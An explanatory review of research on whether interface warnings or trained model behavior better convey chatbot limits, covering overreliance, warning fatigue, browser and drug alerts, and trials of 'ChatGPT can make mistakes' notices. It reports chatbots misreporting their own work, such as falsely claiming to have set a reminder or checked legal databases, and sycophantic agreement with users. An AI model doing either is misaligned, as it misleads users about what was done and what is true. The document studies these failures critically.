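# Interface Warnings Versus Trained Behavior for Conveying the Limits of AI Chatbots

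## What do users misunderstand about chatbots, and what are the two ways to correct them?

An AI chatbot is a program that answers people's messages using a large language model, which has learned from enormous amounts of writing to predict what comes next. Well-known examples are ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Chatbots make factual errors, tend to agree with whoever is using them, and sometimes claim to have done work they have not done. Many users do not allow for these faults. A company can try to correct this misunderstanding by adding warnings to the interface, such as a notice under the text box or a pop-up, or by training the model itself to recognize and state its limits.

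*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), a randomized study of 1,298 UK adults, found that a knowledgeable model does not by itself make its users well informed. Three doctors wrote ten medical scenarios, including one about a student with a sudden, very severe headache, and agreed on the right course of action for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions worth considering. Participants then worked through scenarios using one of three chatbots or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

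When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and the control group's odds of doing so were 1.76 times those of the people using the models. The models alone chose the correct next step 56.3% of the time, while their users did so less than 44.2% of the time, about the same as the control group.

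The researchers read 30 of the transcripts closely, and in 16 of them the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. Even so, the models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of all conversations, depending on the model, but users often left it out of their final answer. Choosing was hard because the chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of those were right. The users' final lists were only slightly more accurate, at 38.7%.

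The models were GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, tested between August and October 2024, so they are several generations old. Newer models would surely score higher alone, but Bean and colleagues thought it unclear whether real users would benefit. Some users clearly can benefit from a model's competence, though not automatically. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* (2026), a trial with 68 medical students, those with a language model picked the correct top diagnosis in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for those without one. Presumably the students knew which details to type in and could tell a good suggestion from a poor one.

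### What users get wrong

Users' most familiar mistake is believing a wrong answer. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people answer questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, then discuss five of them with an AI assistant. The questions were hard enough that an earlier group, choosing between two options, got 47% right. Some participants talked to an assistant instructed to argue for the wrong answer every time. When participants weren't told the correct answers, it persuaded them 48% of the time, and an assistant that was always right did no better. Participants who saw the correct answer after each conversation learned to tell the assistants apart, and followed the accurate one 67% of the time and the inaccurate one 21%. Ordinary chatbots are wrong far less often and aren't instructed to mislead.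 But their users rarely have the correct answers to check against, and conversation alone taught these participants very little about which assistant to believe.

Users can easily mistake a chatbot's agreement for independent judgment. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) note in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* that people often take a quarrel to a chatbot hoping for an outside view. They may instead get sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with and validate users even when those users are wrong. Fortune (2026) reported that participants in the Stanford group's research rated sycophantic and non-sycophantic answers as about equally objective.

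People can still recognize flattery when asked to look for it. In the experiment reported in *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants answering a questionnaire about sycophancy rated the highly sycophantic chatbots as far more sycophantic than the others (an effect size of 2.32 standard deviations, which is very large for a psychology experiment). Noticing it unprompted, during one's own quarrel, is probably harder. Some agreement also doesn't show in the chatbot's tone. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes a task in which people tried to discover the rule behind sequences of numbers. An unmodified chatbot tended to supply examples that fitted the user's current guess. Of the people who instead received random examples of the true rule, 29.5% found it, nearly five times the share among those with the chatbot.

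Other false beliefs concern the product more than its answers, such as what it remembers, has read or has done. In *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues (2025) searched 11,429 programming conversations from 2023 and 2024 with a free chatbot that ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The chatbot had no web access, could not run code and kept nothing between sessions. In 450 conversations the user asked for something that required an ability it lacked, most often reading a web page, though some users may only have been testing it. One user asked for a reminder to call somebody in two days, and the chatbot falsely answered that it had set one for 2pm.

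A count of set phrases found explicit refusals in only 30.7% of the 450 conversations, though it missed milder corrections. The chatbot refused more often when it could not easily fake the result, as with pictures (62.9%), than when it could, as with web pages (25.3%). Users seem to have learned from these refusals. Of those who asked it to read a web page, 18% did so again in another conversation, while nobody who asked for a picture came back to ask for another. O'Brien and colleagues add that some disappointed users may instead have stopped using the chatbot.

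Current products can often browse, run code and remember, which changes what users misunderstand. Some participants in *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025) believed that a chatbot's memory lasts only as long as one chat window, and people who believe this may open a new chat to make it forget what they said. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) traces such errors to two confusions, between the model and the product built on it, and between what a model learned in training and what a company stores in logs or databases. Whether a chatbot remembers a user depends on the product and its settings, so training cannot teach the model one answer that is always correct.

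Other users mistake the chatbot for a person or a professional. Companies sometimes encourage this. In January 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission issued a final order against DoNotPay, with a $193,000 penalty, for marketing its chatbot as the equal of a human lawyer without evidence. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) cites the case. Chatbots sometimes also encourage the mistake by claiming abilities they lack. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) has a category for such messages, including claims that the chatbot can perform physical acts or keep secrets. In a milder form of the mistake, one participant in the medical study justified a decision by saying that the AI "seemed pretty confident". A human adviser's confidence is at least weak evidence of knowledge, but language models often sound just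 as confident when they are wrong.

### The range of remedies

The remedies differ in who decides what the user sees, and when.

| Remedy | What makes it appear | Who writes the words | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed notice | Nothing; everyone sees it | The company | "ChatGPT can make mistakes" |
| Status message | An event that the product's software has recorded | The company | A line showing that a web search ran |
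| Triggered warning | A detector or a rule | The company | A card with a crisis line after a message about suicide |
| Injected instruction | The product's software, always or when a detector fires | The model, following the company's hidden text | A reminder to the model to check a claim before agreeing |
| Learned behavior | The model | The model | "I don't know" in reply to an obscure question |

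A company has more control over the wording and timing of a fixed notice than over a trained model's response, but the response can fit the conversation more closely. The notice always appears, but it isn't tailored to the answer above it. A trained model can object to a specific sentence in a user's plan, though it may fail to do so.

Outside the model, only fixed notices and status messages are strictly deterministic, meaning that the same circumstances always produce the same output. People sometimes apply the term to everything outside the model. A triggered warning has fixed wording, but most detectors are themselves trained models that raise false alarms and miss cases. O'Brien and colleagues ran into this problem when they used language models to look for misconceptions in transcripts. One model missed 11 of the 23 labels that most of the human readers had applied. A keyword rule is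 deterministic in a narrow sense, since the same word always triggers it, but it misses paraphrases.

Status messages have a different limit because they can cover only what the software can record. The software can log that a search ran, but usually not whether the answer agrees with the pages the search found. The source of the message also matters. "Reminder set" is a status message if the calendar software produced it after saving an entry. If the model wrote the same two words, they are a claim, and the user in the 2pm case could not tell the difference. This is why O'Brien and colleagues want products to show their abilities outside the chat, with icons or a standard list of specifications, and above all to show which commonly expected features are missing.

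Injected instructions are harder to classify as interface or trained behavior. The company writes them and can change them in an afternoon, like part of the interface, but they work only because the model has learned to follow instructions. Their effect can be large. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested one model, GPT-5.4-mini, under several system prompts, which are standing instructions placed ahead of the conversation. They asked it factual questions and repeatedly pressed it to accept a different answer. Its accuracy was 81.9% with an instruction to put accuracy above agreement, 59.6% with no added instruction, and 8.7% with an instruction to agree and validate.

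This isn't an easy fix, because even the best instruction left the model wrong on nearly a fifth of the questions. In Naveed and Fain's study, people who used the different versions to discuss policy or improve an email also rated the accurate one less respectful and less satisfying than the rest.

### Doubting, checking and relying

It is tempting to judge a remedy by whether users come away more cautious. Blanchard and colleagues argue that studies of chatbot errors often run together three things:

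- Skepticism is recognizing that an answer may be wrong or may need checking.
- Verification is checking it against another source. A user can attempt this and still not find the error.
- Reliance is whether the answer affects what the user decides.

Overreliance means following the chatbot when its answer is wrong. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) stress in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that it is a behavior, unlike trust, which is a state of mind. Someone may distrust a chatbot but still follow it because checking takes time. The opposite failure, underreliance, means ignoring good advice. Many participants in the medical study underrelied on the chatbot, failing to list a relevant condition it had mentioned. A reminder that chatbots make mistakes would hardly have helped them.

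The goal is appropriate reliance, which means following the chatbot when it is right and not when it is wrong. Suppose a chatbot answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, and a user follows every answer. A warning then makes the user reject 20 answers at random. On average, the user now avoids 2 errors but also rejects 18 correct answers. Overreliance has fallen by a fifth, but the decisions are worse than before unless the user has a better substitute for the rejected answers.

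So a remedy can make users more skeptical but leave their decisions unchanged or make them worse. One reason is that a general warning such as "It can make mistakes" applies equally to correct answers, so it gives users no grounds for rejecting any particular sentence. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment in which a message discrediting AI as a source lowered people's general trust in it but did not significantly reduce the influence of specific false claims that an AI had generated. General warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures in their review.

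Doubting a chatbot also doesn't give users a way to check its answers. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, planted plausible errors in a chatbot's answers and recorded what 77 people did while they solved quizzes, summarized an article and planned a trip. Among those who relied on it most, one recurring pattern was to hesitate, ask the chatbot a follow-up question, and then accept the false information. These people were skeptical and in a way tried to verify the answer, but they checked it with the same chatbot that had made the error. The time limit made the tasks difficult to finish without the chatbot, so the study may exaggerate how readily people accept false information, although plenty of real work has deadlines too.

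Measures that help users check answers look more promising. According to Blanchard and colleagues, source citations, which make an answer easier to check, are associated with less reliance on wrong answers, and descriptions of where a particular system tends to fail helped people catch its errors in three kinds of task.

Blanchard and colleagues also separate remedies that reduce errors from remedies that change how users respond to them. Trained behavior can do either. A model that has learned to say "I'm not sure about this date" still depends on the user to notice, look the date up and act on the result, much as a warning does. If training makes the model get the date right, or stops it from endorsing a bad plan, the user has one less error to catch.

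## Why do people stop heeding warnings?

A warning prevents harm only if somebody acts on it, whether it comes from the interface or from the chatbot itself. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people use tools and systems, were investigating when people act on warnings long before chatbots existed. Many of them use a model developed by the psychologist Michael Wogalter and described in *Research-based guidelines for warning design and evaluation* (Wogalter, Conzola and Smith-Jackson, 2002). In this model, a source sends a message through a channel to a receiver, who must notice it, understand it, believe it, feel motivated to follow it, and act.

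A warning can fail at any of the five steps, so the losses add up. If 80% of the people who reached each step got past it, only about a third would get through all five.

### How a chatbot's footer can fail

A fixed notice under the text box, such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes", can only work if the user sees it. People notice a warning more readily when it is large, bold or colored, and when it appears close to the hazard in time and place. Wogalter and colleagues cite an experiment in which 98% of participants noticed a warning attached to the file cabinet they were working with. A chatbot's footer is usually small and pale, and it sits below the text the user is reading. It is also there before the chatbot has answered anything, and it does not change when an error appears.

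The next step is understanding the warning. Wogalter and colleagues recommend four components: a word that attracts attention, such as "Danger", a description of the hazard, its consequences, and an instruction for avoiding it. Explicit wording works better, so a chemical label should warn of severe lung injury rather than unspecified harm. The footer falls short of this standard. "Mistakes" could mean a misspelled name or an invented court case, and the notice omits what might happen to someone who relies on one. Some footers add advice to check important information, but users must work out what to check and how. A longer notice could explain all this, but fewer people would read it.

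Users who understand the footer may still not believe that it applies to the answer they are reading. People familiar with a product tend to see it as less hazardous and are less likely to comply with its warnings. With a chatbot this is partly reasonable, since someone who has had fifty good answers has some reason to expect another. The fluent, confident text of the answer also competes with the footer, and Wogalter's model includes the influence of everything around a warning.

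Motivation also depends partly on experience. People who had been injured by a consumer product, or knew someone who had, said they would take more precautions than others did. Many chatbot errors go unnoticed, so many users have been misled without learning from it. Checking a chatbot's answers also takes time, and people often use chatbots to save time.

Finally, the user must be able to act. In Liu and colleagues' study, the people who checked a doubtful answer by asking the same chatbot failed at this step.

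### What repetition does

A user who noticed the warning footer in the first week may not see it in the tenth because of habituation, the decline in attention to a signal that keeps recurring without consequence. According to one standard theory, the brain compares each new sight with a model of what it has seen before and suppresses its response when the two match. Because this process is automatic, urging people to pay more attention probably won't help much.

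In *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Vance, Jenkins and colleagues measured habituation to computer security warnings in two experiments. In the first, 15 people spent half an hour a day in a brain scanner for five consecutive days while a camera tracked their eyes. Each day they saw 40 different warnings four times each, mixed with pictures of ordinary software, and rated how severe the warnings were. Half the warnings always looked the same. The others were polymorphic, meaning their appearance changed with each showing. Anderson, Vance and others in the group had tested twelve such changes in an earlier scanner study. This experiment used the four that had held attention best: a symbol, a red background, a jiggle and a zoom.

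Activity in the brain's visual processing areas fell as participants saw the warnings repeatedly. Their eyes came to rest on a warning an average of 9.1 times on the first day and 7.35 times on the fifth. Attention partly recovered overnight, but not enough to offset the decline over the week. Attention fell more slowly for the polymorphic warnings.

Seeing 160 security warnings a day in a scanner is unlike normal use, and people who look less at a warning may still obey it. The second experiment therefore followed 102 students for three weeks as they installed apps on their own phones. Each weekday they picked three apps to try from an app store that the researchers had secretly built. Before each installation, the store listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers had told the students to reject any app that requested one of four risky permissions, such as charging purchases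 to their credit card, and had tested that they knew all four. Students who recommended too many risky apps could supposedly lose their course credit.

At the start, both groups rejected 87% of the risky apps. After three weeks, students whose warnings always looked the same rejected only 55%, while those with polymorphic warnings, which changed in appearance, rejected 76%. The students had seen fewer than five warnings a day on average. Varying the appearance therefore prevented much of the decline, and the benefit lasted all three weeks.

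Habituation may not explain the entire drop. Nearly two-thirds of the 7,248 permission lists contained only harmless items, so the students were also learning that most warnings needed no action. That is closer to warning fatigue, in which people stop responding to warnings after seeing many irrelevant or false ones. Because both groups saw harmless lists, the 21-point gap between them is a better measure of the effect of visual sameness than the drop is.

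A chatbot company could vary its footer in the same way. Varying the content may also help. In an older experiment with alcohol labels, people who saw several warnings in rotation learned more about the hazards than people who saw a single one. But even a footer that kept changing would not show users which answers to doubt.

### Warnings that most people heed

Web browsers offer the best evidence on how much design matters, because they have used both quiet and interrupting warnings and can record what millions of people do. *You've Been Warned* (Egelman, Cranor and Hong, 2008) tested warnings about phishing, in which criminals imitate a trusted website to collect passwords and other personal information. Sixty people came to a laboratory for what they thought was a study of online shopping and bought cheap items from Amazon and eBay with their own accounts and credit cards. The researchers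 then sent them emails that appeared to come from the two companies but linked to fake login pages.

Ten participants used browsers that gave no warning, and nine of them entered their details. Another ten saw a passive warning in Internet Explorer, a small box with no choices or recommendation, and nine of them also entered their details. The other 40 used browsers with interrupting warnings, which covered or disabled the page until the user chose to leave or continue. Of the people who saw one of these warnings, 79% heeded it.

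The passive box failed mainly at the first steps of Wogalter's model. It could take five seconds to appear, and if the user was typing by then, a keystroke closed it. Six of the ten users missed it at least once for this reason. Others read it but didn't know what to do in response.

The two interrupting warnings also had different results. None of the 20 Firefox users gave away their details, but nine of the 20 Internet Explorer users did. Internet Explorer used a very similar page for expired security certificates, a common and usually less serious problem, and half of its users thought they had seen the phishing warning before. Participants who recognized a warning were more likely to ignore it. "Oh, I always ignore those," one said. The groups were small and participants had chosen their own browsers, so the exact gap is uncertain. Still, their comments suggest that seeing minor warnings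 had made them pay less attention to a serious one.

Two Internet Explorer users closed the warning without reading it, went back to the email and clicked the link again. They did this four or five times because they thought the website was broken. They were still safe, because closing the window was the right response. People can therefore skip several steps of Wogalter's model and avoid harm if the easiest response is the safe one, but the easiest response to a chatbot's footer is to ignore it and use the answer.

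Laboratory results like these, and some much worse ones, had convinced many security experts that users ignore warnings regardless of design. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) tested this belief with data from real browsing. Firefox and Chrome recorded how users responded to 25,405,944 warnings, most of them in May and June 2013. The table gives the share of warnings that users clicked through to reach the site.

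| Type of warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware (the site may install harmful software) | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| SSL (the browser can't confirm that the connection is secure) | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Users heeded five of the six types of warning most of the time, so fatigue isn't inevitable. The malware and phishing warnings had the advantage of being almost always right. SSL warnings often appear because a website's owner has misconfigured the server, so an experienced user may have good reason to continue.

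Accuracy can't be the whole explanation, since Firefox users heeded two-thirds of their SSL warnings while Chrome users heeded fewer than a third. Part of the gap is a counting effect, because Firefox could save a user's decision to accept a site, while Chrome repeated the warning on every visit. In Akhawe and Felt's example, someone who turns back from one site but visits another nine times would have a click-through rate of 50% in Firefox and 90% in Chrome. The repetition may also have made Chrome's users more likely to ignore the warning.

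Chrome data showed signs of this. The most common SSL error made up 56% of the warnings, and users clicked through it 81.8% of the time, with about half of those clicks coming within 1.7 seconds. Expired certificates made up 17.6% of the warnings, and users clicked through them 57.4% of the time, with about half of those clicks coming within 2.7 seconds. This is only a correlation, and the errors differ in more than frequency, but it fits what Vance and colleagues' experiments later found.

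Google then redesigned the Chrome warning, and Felt, Ainslie and colleagues reported the results in *Improving SSL Warnings* (2015). Google replaced the technical wording with a short, plain message that attackers might be trying to steal the user's information. It also made the safe choice a bright blue button and hid the option to proceed behind a link marked "Advanced". In an experiment on early versions of Chrome, 30.9% of users heeded the old warning. The new wording alone raised this only to 32.1%, but the new wording and layout together raised it to 58.3%. After the general release, the rate rose from 37% to 62%, and several months later it was still 61%. Most users saw no more than one such warning a month, which may be why the effect lasted.

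The redesign was much less successful at informing people. Felt and colleagues had separate groups read the old or new text, then choose which of two things might happen if they ignored the warning while checking email. Only 49.2% of those who read the new text chose correctly, no better than guessing, compared with 37.7% for the old text. The researchers had mainly wanted to help users understand the danger, but they ended up steering users away from it instead.

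Steering works for a browser because there is one risky action to interrupt and an obvious safe alternative, which is to leave. It is harder to apply to a chatbot, because an interruption before every answer would make the product nearly unusable, and few answers have a ready substitute that the company could steer users toward. Even in a browser, higher compliance has a drawback. Some of the people who turned back were trying to reach a safe site, much like users who reject a chatbot's correct answers after a general warning.

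### When most alarms are false

Interruptions can fail badly when there are too many of them, as happens in hospitals. Prescribing software warns doctors when a drug might be unsafe, for example because it interacts with another drug the patient takes. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006), a review of the research, found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of safety alerts. Many overrides are sensible, because the patient may have taken both drugs together for years or the doctor may already plan to monitor the effects. But a doctor who overrides dozens of unnecessary alerts can easily override an important one too.

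One remedy is to interrupt less often. *Tiering Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts by Severity Increases Compliance Rates* (Paterno et al., 2009) compared two hospitals that used the same information about drug interactions. One sorted its alerts by severity and interrupted doctors only for the more serious ones, while the other presented them all the same way. Doctors at the first hospital accepted 29% of the moderately severe alerts, against 10% at the second. For the most severe alerts the figures were 100% and 34%, but doctors at the first hospital had to comply, because the software wouldn't accept the order until they dropped one of the drugs.

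Such blocks can themselves cause harm. In a randomized trial, Strom and colleagues (2010) tested one that made it very difficult to prescribe the blood thinner warfarin together with a particular antibiotic (*Unintended Effects of a Computerized Physician Order Entry Nearly Hard-Stop Alert to Prevent a Drug Interaction*). Doctors gave up the order after 57% of these alerts, compared with 14% in the control group. But the researchers stopped the trial early because the block had delayed treatment that four patients needed.

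An alarm can go off when nothing is wrong (a false alarm) or stay silent when something is (a miss). *Conceptual Issues in the Study of Dynamic Hazard Warnings* (Joachim Meyer, 2004) separated two responses that these errors might affect. Compliance is acting when the alarm sounds. Reliance is carrying on without checking while the alarm is silent, which is narrower than relying on a chatbot's answer. In the simplest account, false alarms make people slower to comply, and misses make them check for themselves even when the alarm is silent.

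Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007) tested whether the two effects are separate in *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance*. Thirty-two students kept a moving target in position on a screen while watching a set of gauges, with an automatic aid to alert them to faults. Misses mainly reduced the students' reliance on the aid's silence. False alarms reduced both that reliance and their response to alerts, and hurt overall performance more than misses did. This is probably because people notice when an alarm interrupts them for nothing, and they come to doubt the whole system, including its silence.

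Chatbot users may respond differently to misses than the students did, because the students could check the gauges and see what the aid had missed. When a product marks some answers as doubtful, unmarked answers look safer than they would if it marked none. If the detector misses an error, the user will often never find out, and so may trust unmarked answers too much. False alarms are easier to discover, because a user who checks a marked answer and finds it correct knows the check was unnecessary. When errors are rare, even a fairly accurate detector can produce more false alarms than true ones.

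### Why safety engineers warn last

*The Safety Hierarchy and Its Role in Safety Decisions*, by Laughery and Wogalter, explains the order in which safety engineers consider remedies for a hazard. A manufacturer should first try to remove or reduce the hazard by changing the design. If that isn't feasible, it should keep people away from the hazard, as with a punch press that runs only while the operator holds down a switch with each hand. Warnings come last because they are the least reliable. People may not see them, may not understand them, or may understand them and ignore them anyway.

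Their clearest example is a turkey fryer, a large pot of hot oil on a three-legged stand. Children and pets can knock it over, and people have suffered terrible burns. The manual warns owners to keep both away. A fourth leg, shorter legs or a ring around the base would make the fryer more stable at little cost, and would help even if nobody read the manual.

For a chatbot, removing the hazard would mean training the model to make fewer errors or to stop flattering users. A guard could be software that displays "Reminder set" only after the calendar has saved an entry. Notices and pop-ups are warnings, and so are statements of uncertainty that a model is trained to produce, because the user still has to act on them. The hierarchy therefore doesn't always rank training the model above changing the interface. Laughery and Wogalter treat training a product's users as similar to warning them,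 because both depend on changing what people do.

The order is a preference, and several things can complicate it. A safer design may cost too much, spoil the product, or create a new hazard, such as a nonflammable hair spray that is toxic to the eyes. Customers may also want the dangerous feature. Most cars sold in the United States have front seats that recline almost flat, although a seat belt protects a reclining passenger poorly in a crash. Manufacturers could limit the angle, but they chose to warn in the owner's manual instead, partly because they believe customers like the feature and partly because a tired driver can park and rest. Most people don't know about the danger. Laughery and Wogalter describe a guard that would keep most of the benefit: a switch that prevents the car from being driven off while the seat is reclined.

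Companies face a similar choice with flattery, since many users enjoy it. Removing a chatbot's errors can also make it less useful. A model that avoids mistakes by declining every question it might get wrong will withhold many correct answers.

Designers cannot remove every hazard. The article *Navigating the "Safety Hierarchy"*, from In Compliance Magazine, gives the example of the electrical transformers in American backyards and parking lots, which must contain high voltage to work. After several children had crawled into unlocked boxes, manufacturers made the boxes harder to open and added a label to frighten children away. The same article quotes Ralph Barnett, an early advocate of the hierarchy, who wrote in 1985 that it came from consensus, not research. Barnett pointed out that a car or an aircraft has hundreds of hazards that nobody can remove, and that a warning for each would make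 all the warnings useless. A chatbot that answers questions about anything has far more such hazards than a car or an aircraft.

The remedies can also work together. Laughery and Wogalter would still put a warning on the more stable fryer, because hot oil remains dangerous. They put design first because it usually protects people more reliably, which is plausible for a fryer whose fourth leg is there every time someone bumps into it. Training a model is a less certain design change. The model may produce "I don't know" in one conversation and a confident guess in the next, so a company has to test both training and warnings rather than assume that training will protect users better.

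## Does a notice that the chatbot can make mistakes change what people do?

A line of small print under the text box is probably the easiest warning for a chatbot company to add. In experiments, it has had little measurable effect on whether people accept what the chatbot tells them. Warnings that appear inside the answer or address a particular problem have had somewhat more effect, though the evidence is thin.

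### The notices in use

ChatGPT's notice appears directly below the box where users type. *The ethics of using artificial intelligence in scientific research* (2024) quotes it as "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Consider checking important information." Researchers have mostly tested a shorter version that ends "Check important info." Google's Gemini shows a similar footnote throughout the conversation. BGR's *3 Uncomfortable Truths About Using Google Gemini* quotes it as "Gemini can make mistakes, so double-check it."

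The companies offer more detailed advice on their help pages, but users have to go looking for it. OpenAI tells ChatGPT users to treat an answer as a first draft and to verify quotations, data and technical information. Anthropic's *Claude is providing incorrect or misleading responses. What's going on?* explains that Claude can produce quotations that look authoritative but have no basis in fact, and tells users not to make Claude their only source.

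ChatGPT's notice used to be slightly more specific. In 2023 it warned of "inaccurate information about people, places, or facts", none of which the later wording mentions. The software developer Simon Willison called even the 2023 wording a massive understatement, because the chatbot would also invent new details to defend a false claim. In Willison's example, ChatGPT claimed to have double-checked a court case and found it in legal databases, although it had no access to any.

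In February 2024, HuggingChat's sign-up page told people not to use the chatbot for high-stakes decisions or advice, as a screenshot in Microsoft's *Hugging Chat* shows. Guidewire, which makes software for insurers, tells designers in its design guide to put an AI disclaimer next to the content it describes and to avoid a global footer. Microsoft lists both HuggingChat's notice and Gemini's as possible ways to reduce overreliance, but in *Hugging Chat* and *Google Gemini* it cautions that such measures can backfire and that designers should test them with actual users.

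### Trials of the standard wording

Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested ChatGPT's notice on 186 fourth-year medical students. Each student read three patient descriptions, made deliberately ambiguous by including signs of two conditions, and chose between the two diagnoses. After each choice, the student read an explanation, attributed to ChatGPT, of why the other diagnosis was correct, and could then change their answer. A randomly chosen group also saw a prominent warning: "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info."

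Students who saw the warning switched in 15.9% of cases, and students who didn't see it switched in 15.3%, but the trial was too small to establish that the warning doesn't work. The odds of switching (the number of switches divided by the number of times students stayed) were 1.09 times as high with the warning, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.46 to 2.59. Starting from 15.3%, that interval corresponds to switching rates from roughly 8% to 32% with the warning, so the trial couldn't rule out a large effect in either direction.

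The students also relied little on ChatGPT's advice, which left little for the warning to change. They kept their own diagnosis about five times out of six, even after reading an argument against it. Kıyak and colleagues measured this reliance with the weight of advice, which is 0 for someone who ignores the advice and 1 for someone who adopts it completely. The students averaged 0.15, half the average in earlier studies of advice. The researchers suggest that the students already found ChatGPT so hard to believe that a warning could hardly lower its credibility further. A notice might have more effect on the people who most need it, those who believe most of what a chatbot tells them.

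One result weakly suggested that the warning made students think. Among students who kept their diagnosis, 60% of those who were warned explained why they disagreed with the AI, compared with 51% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. Because both diagnoses were plausible in every case, the trial couldn't measure whether the students' decisions got better or worse.

*Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) provides stronger evidence that the notice does nothing. In the first experiment, 603 American adults read an article. Most read a one-sided case for trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for companies and the rich eventually benefit everyone. The researchers had made this article from ChatGPT's answers. One group then saw ChatGPT's notice, in the same words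 that the medical students saw. After a short word puzzle, everyone rated how much they agreed with statements such as the claim that lower taxes for corporations and high earners would benefit all of society.

The article shifted people's opinions, and the notice did not significantly reduce its influence or people's trust in AI-generated information. The results on influence were nearly six times as likely if the notice had no effect as if it had one. This is moderate evidence of no effect, which is more than a non-significant result alone provides. However, it applies to a single reading of an article on a political topic, not to a conversation in which the user wanted help with something.

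A more specific warning can also have little effect. In an online experiment in Germany, 508 adults read a chat in which a chatbot answered questions about nanoparticles in sunscreen. Half of them first saw a notice warning that nobody knew where the chatbot's data came from and that the data might be of poor quality. The notice had no significant effect on how trustworthy people found the chatbot or how credible they found its answers. People who saw the notice rated the chatbot slightly less objective, but the difference was smaller than the researchers had decided in advance would matter. People's existing attitudes to chatbots were much more strongly related to their ratings than the notice was.

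More than half of the participants failed a question about whether they had been told about the chatbot's data, so many may have overlooked or forgotten the notice. Excluding those who failed didn't change the result. It isn't obvious that the notice should have lowered ratings, because everything the chatbot said about sunscreen was correct, and it isn't a mistake to keep believing a correct answer after seeing a general warning.

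A plainer notice may have even less effect. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), a banner disclosing only that the chatbot was an AI changed none of the participants' ratings of it.

### Warnings inside the answer

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, got a more encouraging result with a warning at the end of each answer. They recruited 400 people online and gave them two difficult reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with five options each. Participants also estimated from photographs how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in a jar. They first answered alone, then read advice from GPT-4o and answered again, with a small bonus for accuracy. The advice on the LSAT questions was right half the time.

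The participants saw the advice in one of four forms. A control group saw it unchanged. A second group saw it with a disclaimer asking them to verify the information because "I may not have complete information about your context". A third group saw it with highlights on words the model had assigned a low probability. The last group received an argument or calculation that pointed to an answer without stating it.

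To judge these versions, Bo and colleagues looked only at cases in which the participant's first answer differed from the advice, because only then does the participant have to choose. They used three measures:

- Relative LLM reliance is the share of cases with good advice in which the participant followed it. A low figure means underreliance.
- Relative self-reliance is the share of cases with bad advice in which the participant did not follow it. A low figure means overreliance.
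- The appropriate reliance ratio divides the rate at which people followed good advice by the rate at which they followed bad advice. A ratio of 1 means that they followed both equally often, so they weren't telling them apart.

On the LSAT questions, the control group followed correct advice 66% of the time. Its relative self-reliance was 44%, so it followed wrong advice the other 56% of the time, for a ratio of about 1.2 (66/56). With the disclaimer, people followed correct advice 71% of the time and wrong advice 44% of the time, a ratio of about 1.6. The table shows all four groups, with the ratios Bo and colleagues published.

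| Form of the advice | Followed correct advice | Followed wrong advice | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 66% | 56% | 1.17 |
| With the disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 1.62 |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 1.35 |
| Answer implied but not stated | 58% | 37% | 1.54 |

People followed wrong advice less often with all three changes. With highlighting and implied answers, they also seemed to follow correct advice less often, although those drops were not statistically significant. Only the disclaimer significantly improved the ratio.

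The ratio can be high even when a person ignores nearly all the advice. Someone who followed 10% of the correct advice and 5% of the wrong advice would have a ratio of 2, higher than any group's in the table, but would lose almost all the benefit of asking. The disclaimer group's result is more persuasive than the implied-answer group's because its ratio rose without people following less of the correct advice.

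Even so, this is weak evidence. If the disclaimer made no difference, an improvement this large would still appear by chance about 4% of the time. Bo and colleagues made 36 comparisons of this kind across the two tasks, so they could expect one or two to pass the usual 5% threshold by luck. The disclaimer also didn't significantly improve people's final scores, partly because many participants started with a wrong answer. If they then rejected wrong advice, this counted as better reliance but earned them no marks. Across all the groups, participants got 36.0% of the LSAT questions right alone and 46.1% with advice. They could have reached 62.1% by always choosing correctly between their own answer and the model's.

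On the estimation task, the disclaimer seems to have made people more cautious about advice in general, but no better at telling good advice from bad. Bad advice meant a number no closer to the truth than the participant's own guess. People adopted bad advice almost completely 32% of the time without the disclaimer and 21% with it. They also adopted good advice less often with the disclaimer, 39% of the time compared with 47%, though this drop and the change in the ratio between the two rates could be due to chance. Bo and colleagues suggest that the two tasks differed partly because the estimation advice was longer and more detailed, and they warn against assuming that a result from one task will hold for another.

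The disclaimer had another benefit on the LSAT questions, where people in the disclaimer group gained less confidence after following wrong advice than after following correct advice. Across all groups, people gained more confidence when they had made the wrong choice about whether to trust the model than when they had made the right one.

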